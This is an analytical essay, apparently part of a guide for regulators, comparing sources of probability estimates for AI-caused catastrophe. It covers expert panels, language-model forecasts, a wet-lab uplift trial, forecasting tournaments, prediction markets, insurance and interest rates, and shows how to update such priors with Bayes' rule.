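*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in November 2025. The panel's 339 experts answer new questions every month. In May and June 2026, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how their estimates changed with the speed of AI progress.

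In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked language models similar questions. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) uses the median forecast of four models, and the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares that median with the experts' overall median.

| Forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
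| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO language models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A regulator can use the panel's conditional forecasts to decide in advance how to revise her baseline. For instance, she could start from 2% by 2050 and move towards 5% if AI comes to match the rapid scenario.

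Dividing a forecast for 2050 by the number of years does not give the risk for each year. AIRO's 6% comes to about 0.25% a year on average, but the models' forecast for the next twelve months was only 0.01%, so the forecasts place nearly all of the danger later. The 6% could reasonably support a rule that shapes which models exist in 2040, but it would be hard to use it to justify a rule that applied only for the next year.

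Forecasts from the four AIRO models also varied, from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The other two models were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so all four come from Anthropic or OpenAI. They were probably trained on much of the same writing about AI risk, including earlier human forecasts. Their median is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts would be.

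The definition of a catastrophe can matter more than the choice of forecaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, about seventy times the expert panel's 0.3% by 2030.

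Much of this gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to something intangible, such as democracy, while the panel's threshold was more than 800 million deaths. When the institute asked its panel about an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050. Saeri and colleagues also used means, whereas the panel's figures are medians.

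But the answers may be too high even for the lower bar. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. The categories overlap, so the experts' answers don't strictly imply this. Still, people who consider risks one at a time may give probabilities that each look modest but together imply more overall risk than they believe there is. Saeri and colleagues call the 10% line a reference level for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to their severity scale could move a risk across it.

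### Language models as panellists

Language models can also replace the experts in a Delphi study, which makes the study easy to repeat. Lorenz and Fritz gave a model five professional roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and also used a language model as the facilitator.

Most risk estimates can't be checked against a known answer, so the researchers tested the method on benchmark scores, which can. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and had the panels estimate it from the other agents' scores. Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmark, which suggests that the estimates relied on prior knowledge of each agent.

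This test is easier than a regulator's task because the panel knows the scores of agents similar to the hidden one. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Regulators face the same situation whenever they forecast what next year's models will make possible.

The comparison with human panels is encouraging but hard to interpret. The two groups of experts in the Cybench workshop on hacking puzzles and malware differed by 16.6 points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel differed from the more worried group by only 5 points. The panel can therefore reproduce one reasonable view, but the comparison doesn't show that this view is correct.

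Simulated experts help most when a study has to be repeated. In the earlier study of ransomware against small businesses, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two, $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. The researchers found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. With human experts, they would have had to bring the whole panel back.

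Simulated panels understate their uncertainty, however. Their ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. After the facilitator's summary, the five roles differed by an average of 0.5 points when they ran on the same model, while the same role on different models differed by 4.4, so five roles on one model are close to a single opinion. A regulator could use simulated panels to find unclear questions before a human study and to update the study's results afterwards, but she shouldn't count them as extra experts.

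### The wet-lab trial

One recent experiment compared experts' forecasts about AI and biology with a measured result. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several LLMs from summer 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that researchers commonly use.

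Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
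| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected LLMs to help, but the novices who had them did slightly worse, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about four novices succeeded with LLMs and about five without. With numbers that small, the true success rate with LLMs could plausibly be from about 2% to 13%. The trial therefore can't rule out that LLMs helped somewhat, but the overall forecast of 27% was clearly too high.

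The virologists made the worst forecasts even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard simple techniques are for a beginner. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for preferring superforecasters to specialists in general.

The researchers also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. After the respondents learned the trial's result, the median fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. As a group, the respondents would have raised their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that LLMs made novices five times as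 likely to succeed.

This second 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the biorisk study's forecast that the risk would rise to 1.5% once models passed a virology test, because models had already passed it by the time of the survey. The survey used a different group of forecasters, and some of them may not have known about the test. Experts may also overstate how much a capability matters when a researcher asks them to imagine it, as some experts in the Cybench workshop suspected they had done. A regulator should therefore be wary of a conditional forecast until somebody has checked whether forecasters change their estimates as predicted once the condition is met.

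Whether a rule is worthwhile can depend on which of the two baselines the regulator uses. The $1 billion rule in the earlier example had a trigger probability of about 0.9% a year for an epidemic costing $220 billion. The 1.2 percentage points that AI adds in the biorisk study exceed that trigger, which justifies the rule. The later estimate of 0.2% falls short, even if AI were responsible for all of it. But if the average epidemic killed 2 million people, the trigger would fall to about 0.045%, and the rule would be worthwhile if AI accounted for at least about a quarter of the 0.2%. Research on how severe such an epidemic would be may therefore help the regulator more than another survey about its probability.

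### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested forecasters on a wider range of questions. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The two groups' forecasts did not converge for most kinds of risk, although the organisers had hoped that discussion and prizes would bring them closer, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported when the results came out.

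The disagreement was especially large for engineered diseases. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (Williams) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of one causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.01%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%. During the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly from people who already worked on existential risk.

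The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave a higher chance than the superforecasters did of a disease killing a tenth of humanity, yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero. The superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks. The experts may have thought such a disease would arise in some other way, or they may not have compared their answers. An organiser can catch inconsistencies by asking for both the total risk and the risk from each cause, and sending back any answers that don't add up.

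By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that continued the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts raised accuracy considerably, though not clearly above that of the trend formula. These results support using the median for ordinary short-run questions, but they offer little evidence about which rule is best for rare disasters, where the few worried experts might be right.

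Forecasters greatly underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four measures, and experts had given 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

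Together with the laboratory trial, these results suggest that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI models improve on tests and overestimated how much those improvements help novices in practice. These errors bias risk estimates in opposite directions. A regulator who doubled every expert forecast because experts had underestimated AI progress would have made the forecasts for the trial even less accurate.

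She also can't use the tournament to find out whom to trust about extinction. The correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk were all close to zero. Among both the most and the least accurate forecasters, some were very worried and others hardly at all. The best language model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but that doesn't show its estimate for 2050 is any better than theirs.

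### The dispute over extinction probabilities

Most of the probabilities in the public argument about extinction didn't come from an elicitation. In a September 2026 column for the *Financial Times*, the economist Tim Harford mentions an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford asks whether exchanging such numbers is a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one.

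Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued 2026) argues that governments should not rely on these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can count similar past events, as car insurers do, or calculate the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. Otherwise she can only offer her own judgement.

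Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk cannot be estimated by counting past events because none is similar enough. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but we cannot infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Nor can the risk be calculated from theory, because there is no theory of how AI would develop and behave. That leaves judgement, and they think judgement alone is a poor reason for the state to restrict people's freedom. A government that bans open releases of AI models, for example, owes the people who lose by it an explanation they could reasonably accept.

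Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replied to the original essay on the website Lawfare in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that governments have long acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. If a state could never act on beliefs that reasonable people reject, it would have to give up much of its existing law. Where a technology might cause a catastrophe, he favours the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

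He also thinks forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction by breaking it into steps. AI already outperforms people in many narrow fields, existing systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody intended, and more capable species have often driven others extinct. A forecaster can give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities.

Tokson is right that a regulator doesn't need an exact probability to act. His precedents are good reasons to take each step seriously, but they hardly narrow down its probability. If a forecaster could defend anything from 10% to 90% for each of three steps, the product could be anything from 0.1% to 73%. His worst-case rule doesn't require a probability, but it ignores how likely the worst case is. He also relies on a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. The 2026 expert panel's median estimate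 was a 5% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that would leave most people alive, so expert estimates depend a good deal on which experts a researcher asks and how.

On extinction, then, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about numbers. Their argument applies almost as well to the 2% and 6% forecasts for 2050, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is nearly as far from anything on record as extinction is, and nobody has shown which forecasters are good at predicting either. It would be a mistake to write a law that applies above 3% and then treat AIRO's 6% as proof that it applies. Tokson's reply supports measures that make sense across the whole range of estimates, such as incident reports and safety tests, but it gives much less support to an expensive ban that would be justified if the risk were 6% but not if it were 1%.

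Their argument is weaker against the epidemic forecasts. Nobody has caused an epidemic with the help of AI, but forecasters can draw on records of natural epidemics, laboratory accidents and biological attacks. In the 2022 tournament, teams usually started from a yearly chance of about 0.3% of a natural disease killing 1% of humanity within five years, then lowered it because medicine has improved. For biological weapons, most forecasters counted only attacks that had reached the stated death toll, which usually gave a rate of zero, while others wanted to include attempts. A critic who disputes the choice of comparison can at least see it and propose another. Researchers can also test part of the path to an epidemic, as the laboratory trial did. A regulator can reasonably use 0.2% to 1.5% a year as a baseline range and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why.

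Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of more ordinary harms. Narayanan advises the expert panel and calls it extremely valuable. The panel forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If that growth continued, losses would reach about $27 billion in 2026 and $87 billion in 2031. The panel's median for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, so the experts expect growth to slow even if AI improves quickly. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had trouble predicting more accurately than the trend, so a regulator might want to hear the panel's reasons before accepting a forecast below it.

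## When a market price is a reasonable prior

A regulator might prefer to take her prior from a prediction market price because traders lose money if their forecasts are wrong, unlike the experts in these surveys. A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people commonly read a price of 6 cents as a 6% probability. The two largest exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, passed $150 billion in combined lifetime trading in April 2026, according to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026). Commentators now cite their prices alongside opinion polls.

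### How trading turns beliefs into a price

Suppose a Yes contract, which pays $1 if an event happens, costs 6 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 10% chance expects it to pay 10 cents on average, so she buys, and her order pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 3% can buy a No contract, which costs 94 cents and pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Each pair of Yes and No contracts costs $1 and pays $1, so at a price of 6 cents, Yes buyers supply 6% of the money and No buyers supply 94%.

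The economist Charles Manski objected in 2006 that the share of money on Yes need not equal the traders' average belief. If all traders have equal budgets and each spends everything on whichever side looks cheap, a price of 20 cents means that a fifth of them think the chance is above 20% and the rest think it is below. The price doesn't show how far above or below. If that fifth think the chance is barely over 20% and the others think the event is impossible, the average belief is 4%. If that fifth are certain it will happen and the others put the chance just under 20%, the average is 36%.

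Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that prices remain informative if traders are more careful with their money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) summarises their result. If traders value each doubling of their wealth equally, they bet more the further the price is from their own estimates, and the price settles at the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

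Weighting traders' estimates by their money can change the price a great deal. Suppose three traders put a risk at 2%, 5% and 20%, and the first two have $1,000 each while the third has $8,000. The simple average is 9%, but the price would be 16.7 cents. When traders roughly agree, the regulator can ignore the weighting. On AI risk, where experts' estimates of the same epidemic differed two-hundredfold, the price could depend heavily on which of them has the most money.

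### How often prices turn out right

Markets have a good record on elections. Maresca cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, with 964 polls from five American presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time.

The newer exchanges cover many more subjects, and their accuracy varies by subject. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price paid out about 69%. Political prices were too close to 50 cents at nearly every horizon, and Polymarket showed the same pattern. Sports prices were close to correct in the last two days before settlement but too close to 50 cents more than a month ahead.

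Le summarises these errors with a number b, which a reader can use to correct a price:

corrected odds ≈ (odds implied by the price)^b.

If b is 1, the price needs no correction. For political contracts on Kalshi more than a month from their close, b was 1.73. A price of 10 cents implies odds of 1 to 9, and raising 1/9 to the power 1.73 gives odds of about 1 to 45, or a probability of 2.2%. (This leaves out a second, smaller adjustment for markets where Yes wins unusually often or rarely.) About half of the variation Le found in b was statistical noise, so the correction is rough. Le also excluded prices below 5 cents, which are the ones a regulator would most want to correct.

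*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) studied very cheap contracts using 588 million trades on Polymarket. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, so the events happened less often than their prices implied, but the estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with a small gain. The loss was 6% when each contract counted equally. Cheap contracts gained 4% when related contracts, such as those on the different candidates in one election, were grouped and each group counted equally.

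Buyers of cheap technology contracts lost about a fifth of their money under both of the study's main methods, though only one result was statistically clear. If that loss applied evenly across these contracts, a 5-cent price would imply a probability of about 4%. This one-point correction is small compared with the four-point gap between the expert panel's 2% estimate and the language models' 6% estimate for a global catastrophe by 2050.

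More trading seems to make market prices more accurate, but only in longer markets. An analysis in the magazine Asterisk (2026) examined 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket questions whose answers might be useful to someone. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, while shorter markets showed no significant relationship. The analysis also describes a large error in Kalshi's early COVID-19 markets, which averaged only $8,000 of trading each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, a contract on German cases exceeding 35,000 was priced at 3%, and cases did exceed that number.

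Large trades do not always improve a price. In Kalshi's political markets, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the observed frequencies than prices in single-contract trades. Le found no reliable sign of this on Polymarket.

Unlike these exchanges, Metaculus combines probabilities stated by its users, and nobody buys or sells anything. Some of its contests offer prizes, including $35,000 for one on AI and jobs. Forecasters there don't have to tie up money for years, which is an advantage on distant questions, but they also have less reason to spend weeks on research. The Asterisk analysis found too few questions in common to compare the two kinds of site, and concludes that the exchanges have not shown their prices to be more accurate than earlier forecasting methods. Its author used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus and now runs a company that sells AI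 forecasts, but the conclusion seems fair, since it is only that nobody has done the comparison.

### What a price needs before a regulator can rely on it

A market price is a reasonable prior when the outcome is clearly defined, the contract settles soon, enough money is at stake and informed people can trade. Manipulating the price must also cost more than it earns, and the payout must be in money that would still have value if the event occurred. Few questions about AI risk meet all of these conditions.

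The first difficulty is often finding an outcome that can be verified. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a newsletter essay by economists who want more such markets, gives the example of a contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030. The sales figures are easy to look up, but nobody can observe whether AI caused the increase. A contract on an AI-enabled epidemic has the same problem, because investigators may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model. A contract on any human-caused epidemic is clearer, but the regulator must then estimate how much of the risk comes from AI.

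Even a clear question needs someone to declare the answer. On Polymarket, a disputed outcome can go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. *Mantic Monday* explains that voters on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to the winners, so each voter tries to pick the side that others will pick. They usually settle on the true answer because it is the obvious one to coordinate on. When the facts are ambiguous, as they might be after a suspected AI attack, the price partly reflects traders' guesses about the vote.

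Few AI questions attract much money. Asterisk counts dozens of AI markets with $25 million of trading in total, mostly about which company will have the best model on a given date. Kalshi runs one called "Best AIs this week?", which it settles using Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. Polymarket's whole technology category accounts for 1.1% of the money in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, compared with 37% for sports. A regulator could use the "best model" contracts to follow competition between companies, but they would not help her estimate the chance of a disaster.

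Traders will bet on dangers other than AI once those dangers are in the news. Asterisk found 2,821 contracts on risks such as military strikes, measles and bank failures, with a median trading volume of $82,000. The analysis found no case in which a market price was the source of a news story, which suggests that such markets would be of little use for spotting a new danger from AI.

The newsletter essay proposes that AI companies and donors sponsor better contracts by paying traders who keep buy and sell offers open. Polymarket already allows this. The essay says nobody knows how much sponsorship it would take to produce a useful price. The contracts it proposes concern employment, wages and AI capabilities rather than disasters.

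A price's accuracy also depends on who may trade. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite research that found a small group of persistently skilled traders on Polymarket, whose trades tended to make later prices more accurate. The people who know most about a new AI model's dangers are probably employees who have seen unpublished test results. Their employers have good reasons to forbid them to trade on those results, but if these employees don't trade, the price can hardly reflect more than the public already knows.

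Manipulation is cheap in a thin market. Suppose a developer must run a $10 million safety programme if the price of a Yes contract on some event stays above 5 cents, and the event's true probability is 6%. The developer buys 500,000 No contracts at an average of 95 cents, which pushes the Yes price down to 4 cents. Each No contract is worth 94 cents on average, so the developer expects to lose $5,000. In a busier market, other traders would buy the underpriced Yes contracts, and the developer would have to keep spending. Even if it needed a hundred times as many No contracts, its expected loss would be $500,000, a twentieth of the $10 million it saves.

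Someone could also try to change the outcome itself. According to the newsletter essay, a trader with a few million dollars can distort the sales of one product but not national employment figures. A contract on a cyberattack is much easier to manipulate, because one person could bet that the attack will happen and then carry it out.

### Distant dates

Traders in long-dated contracts give up the return they could earn elsewhere. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening by the end of a ten-year contract, every trader knows this, and other investments pay 4% a year. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to 1.04^10, or about $1.48. A Yes contract pays 5 cents on average, so buying it is worthwhile only below

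5 / 1.48 = 3.4 cents.

A No contract pays 95 cents on average, so a trader will pay at most 95 / 1.48 = 64.2 cents for it. This means the Yes price has to exceed

100 − 64.2 = 35.8 cents

before anyone gains by betting against the event. If the price is anywhere between 3.4 and 35.8 cents, nobody profits from correcting it. (A trader could sell early, but she gains only if somebody else has moved the price by then.) The range is much narrower for shorter contracts.

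| Time until payment | Yes prices that no trader profits from correcting, if the true chance is 5% |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.0 to 5.9 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 to 8.7 cents |
| 5 years | 4.1 to 21.9 cents |
| 10 years | 3.4 to 35.8 cents |

The regulator has to infer the probability from the price. On the same assumptions, any ten-year price below about 32 cents is consistent with an event that cannot happen, because betting against the event at that price costs more than 68 cents, and even a guaranteed $1 in ten years is worth only 68 cents today.

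Polymarket ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months the No side traded at around 96 cents. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) points out that a buyer at that price would earn about 4.2%, but only by locking up the money for most of the year, so the 4-cent Yes price should not be read as a 4% chance. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, a post about the same contract, observes that traders could replace it with one certain to resolve No, whose price would depend only on how much they expected to want their cash later in the year.

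Within the range that nobody corrects, prices of unlikely events tend to be too high. If a contract costs 20 cents and is worth 22, a buyer gains 2 cents on average from a stake of 20, a return of 10%. If it is worth 18, a trader betting against it gains the same 2 cents but has to stake 80, so the return is 2.5%. Underpricing therefore attracts money more readily than overpricing, and the economist Werner Antweiler showed that this pushes prices towards 50 cents. Maresca also cites a study of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, which found that prices were fairly accurate close to the date and significantly biased further from it.

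Gebele and Matthes tried to measure how much of this error comes from the cost of waiting. They used contracts that traders treated as nearly certain for at least a week and estimated the discount for each length of delay. Correcting prices for this discount removed 48% to 88% of the relationship between time and apparent error. Some of these contracts may have been slightly uncertain, in which case the method attributes too much of the error to the delay.

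An exchange can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. If it paid the full 4% on every stake for ten years, the range in the example would shrink to a single price of 5 cents. Kalshi introduced interest in October 2024, and Polymarket has paid 4% on selected long-dated markets since September 2025. But the exchanges can change their rates, and traders who could earn more in stocks still have a reason to stay away. Interest also depends on a position's current value, so a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250 rather than the $500 she invested.

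Few long contracts have ended since these changes, so Maresca tested the idea on simulated traders played by language models. Extending a market from four days to two years increased the average error by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in theory. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy, and the share of wealth that traders put into the market rose from 17% to 62%. These results are encouraging, but language models seem to trade more rationally than people do, and two years is much shorter than the horizon of most forecasts of AI catastrophe.

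### Contracts on extinction

A contract that pays if humanity dies out fails for another reason. A trader who buys Yes can never spend the payout, so the contract is worth nothing to her however likely she thinks extinction is. A trader who buys No cares only about the worlds in which she survives, and she wins in all of them. She therefore gains whenever No returns more than other investments, which over ten years at 4% means whenever Yes costs more than 32 cents. This threshold doesn't depend on the probability of extinction, so at any lower price, two traders who put the risk at 1% and 50% would behave the same way.

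Some economists still want people who predict catastrophe to bet on it in ordinary markets. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* describes Tyler Cowen's argument that fear of a disaster should affect prices before the disaster arrives, so those who foresee it can profit in time. According to the column, this works for milder dangers. Fear of AI-enabled hacking, for example, has helped to more than double the security company CrowdStrike's share price in six months. For extinction, though, the trade works only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to sell, and they may never do so.

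Smaller catastrophes are an intermediate case. If traders think there is a 50% chance that the exchange would survive to pay them, a contract that pays $1 if a 5% event happens is worth 2.5 cents. If they expect to need the money badly afterwards because they would be poor, they might pay more than 5 cents.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that pays out without waiting for the event. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. If that is 1%, the market lasts about 100 forecasts on average. The organiser then uses the last forecast in place of the truth and pays earlier forecasters according to how much each moved the estimate towards it. The last few receive a flat fee instead, because they could otherwise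 gain by misleading the person whose forecast determines their pay.

Suppose a forecaster moves the estimate from 2% to 6% under a logarithmic scoring rule with stakes of $1,000 per point. She earns about $15 if the final forecast is 5% and loses about $19 if it is 2%.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that no forecaster gains by lying if she expects the others to be honest. If everybody repeats the starting estimate, nobody earns anything. The design removes both the long wait and the worthless payout, so an organiser could use it to forecast extinction risk.

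But the proof assumes that all forecasters start with the same prior and have separate pieces of evidence. Forecasters of extinction disagree mostly about the prior, and many have read the same few arguments. A sceptic who expects the last forecaster to be a worrier would then earn more by raising her forecast than by being honest. Tests of related methods have had mixed results, and Srinivasan and colleagues warn that the probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to obtain this way. A regulator could reasonably use such a market as a quick expert survey with better incentives, but she should not treat the result as a price that will be tested against what happens.

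### Insurance

An insurance premium also implies a probability. If a policy costs $300,000 a year and pays $10 million after a disaster, an insurer that expects to at least break even must think the yearly chance of disaster is 3% or less. Its estimate must be below 3% if part of the premium covers expenses and profit.

Insurers are mostly avoiding pricing AI risk. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings for general business liability policies across 49 American states by mid-2026. Some specialist cover exists, but Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, limits its policy for AI errors to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned in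 its IPO filing that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

This retreat doesn't mean that insurers consider a catastrophe likely. *The coverage gap* quotes a broker at Aon who thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. Insurers fear a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. Ordinary liability insurance works because most customers have no claim in a given year, but such a fault could affect nearly all of them together. An insurer would have to refuse that risk or charge heavily for it even if the chance were small.

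The remaining policies also provide little information about catastrophic risk. A company that sells AI insurance estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in conventional policies that don't mention AI, and that this exposure is largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents and that lawsuits are mostly about intellectual property. Premiums based on such claims would not help estimate the risk of engineered epidemics.

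*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) suggests using insurers' expertise on AI disasters without asking them to sell cover, through an exercise like the one the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Since 2017 the Treasury has required all but the smallest insurers in its terrorism programme to estimate their losses from an imagined attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malicious software disables a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the location, the types of building affected and the length of the outage, and calculate what they would owe. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

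The exercise would give the regulator only a loss estimate, because insurers estimate what an attack would cost if it happened. She could use that figure to work out a trigger probability, but she would need another source for the actual probability of a disaster. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants had an estimated cost of more than $240 billion. If an AI disaster cost that much, the trigger for the earlier $1 billion rule would be about 0.8% a year.

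Catastrophe bonds could supply a market price to use as a prior. Their investors earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors who accept three percentage points of extra yearly interest for the risk of losing everything presumably put the yearly chance of the disaster at no more than about 3%. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes such bonds for AI, with a surcharge that depends on each developer's safety practices. Investors would need a clear definition of an AI disaster, and the bonds could not cover one that destroyed the financial system.

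### Interest rates

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that interest rates already contain a forecast of transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Long-term real rates (rates after inflation) were low, so the three concluded that markets did not expect such AI within about 30 years.

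Real interest rates are a much better signal of an expected economic boom than of a small risk of extinction. In a standard model, if expected growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, the real interest rate rises by about eight percentage points. A 6% chance of extinction spread evenly over 24 years raises it by only about 0.26 points, and a 2% chance by about 0.08. To tell those two risks apart, the regulator would have to detect a difference of less than a fifth of a point, and long-term rates often move that much within weeks for reasons unrelated to AI.

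A large rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret too. It could mean that investors expect rapid growth or fear extinction, or just that governments and data-centre builders are borrowing heavily. Low rates are some evidence against a widely expected boom, if bond traders have thought seriously about AI, but a regulator can't use them to choose between 2% and 6%.

### Updating from a prior

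Once the regulator has a prior, she can revise it with Bayes' rule:

new odds = prior odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real.

Suppose half of dangerous models fail a certain safety test, but only a tenth of safe ones do. A dangerous model is therefore five times as likely to fail as a safe one. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 2%, a failure raises the odds of danger from 2:98 to 10:98, which is a probability of 9.3%. With a prior of 6%, the odds rise from 6:94 to 30:94, or 24.2%.

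| Prior | After one such result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.3% | 33.8% | 71.8% |
| 6% | 24.2% | 61.5% | 88.9% |

With so little evidence, the decision can depend on the prior. In the earlier release example, with no option to wait, a permanent ban was better than release when the chance of irreversible harm exceeded 10%. After one failed test, a regulator who started at 2% would still allow the release, while one who started at 6% would forbid it. Two or three failures would lead both to forbid it, but only if each failure is separate evidence. Running nearly the same test three times would not justify multiplying the odds by five each time.

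Any distortion in a market price also distorts the probability calculated from it. Under the earlier assumptions, a ten-year contract at 5 cents is consistent with any probability from zero to about 7.4%. After one failed test, the range is zero to about 29%, so the regulator cannot tell whether the probability exceeds the 10% limit. A three-month contract at the same price would be much more useful to her if the danger she cares about could arrive within three months.

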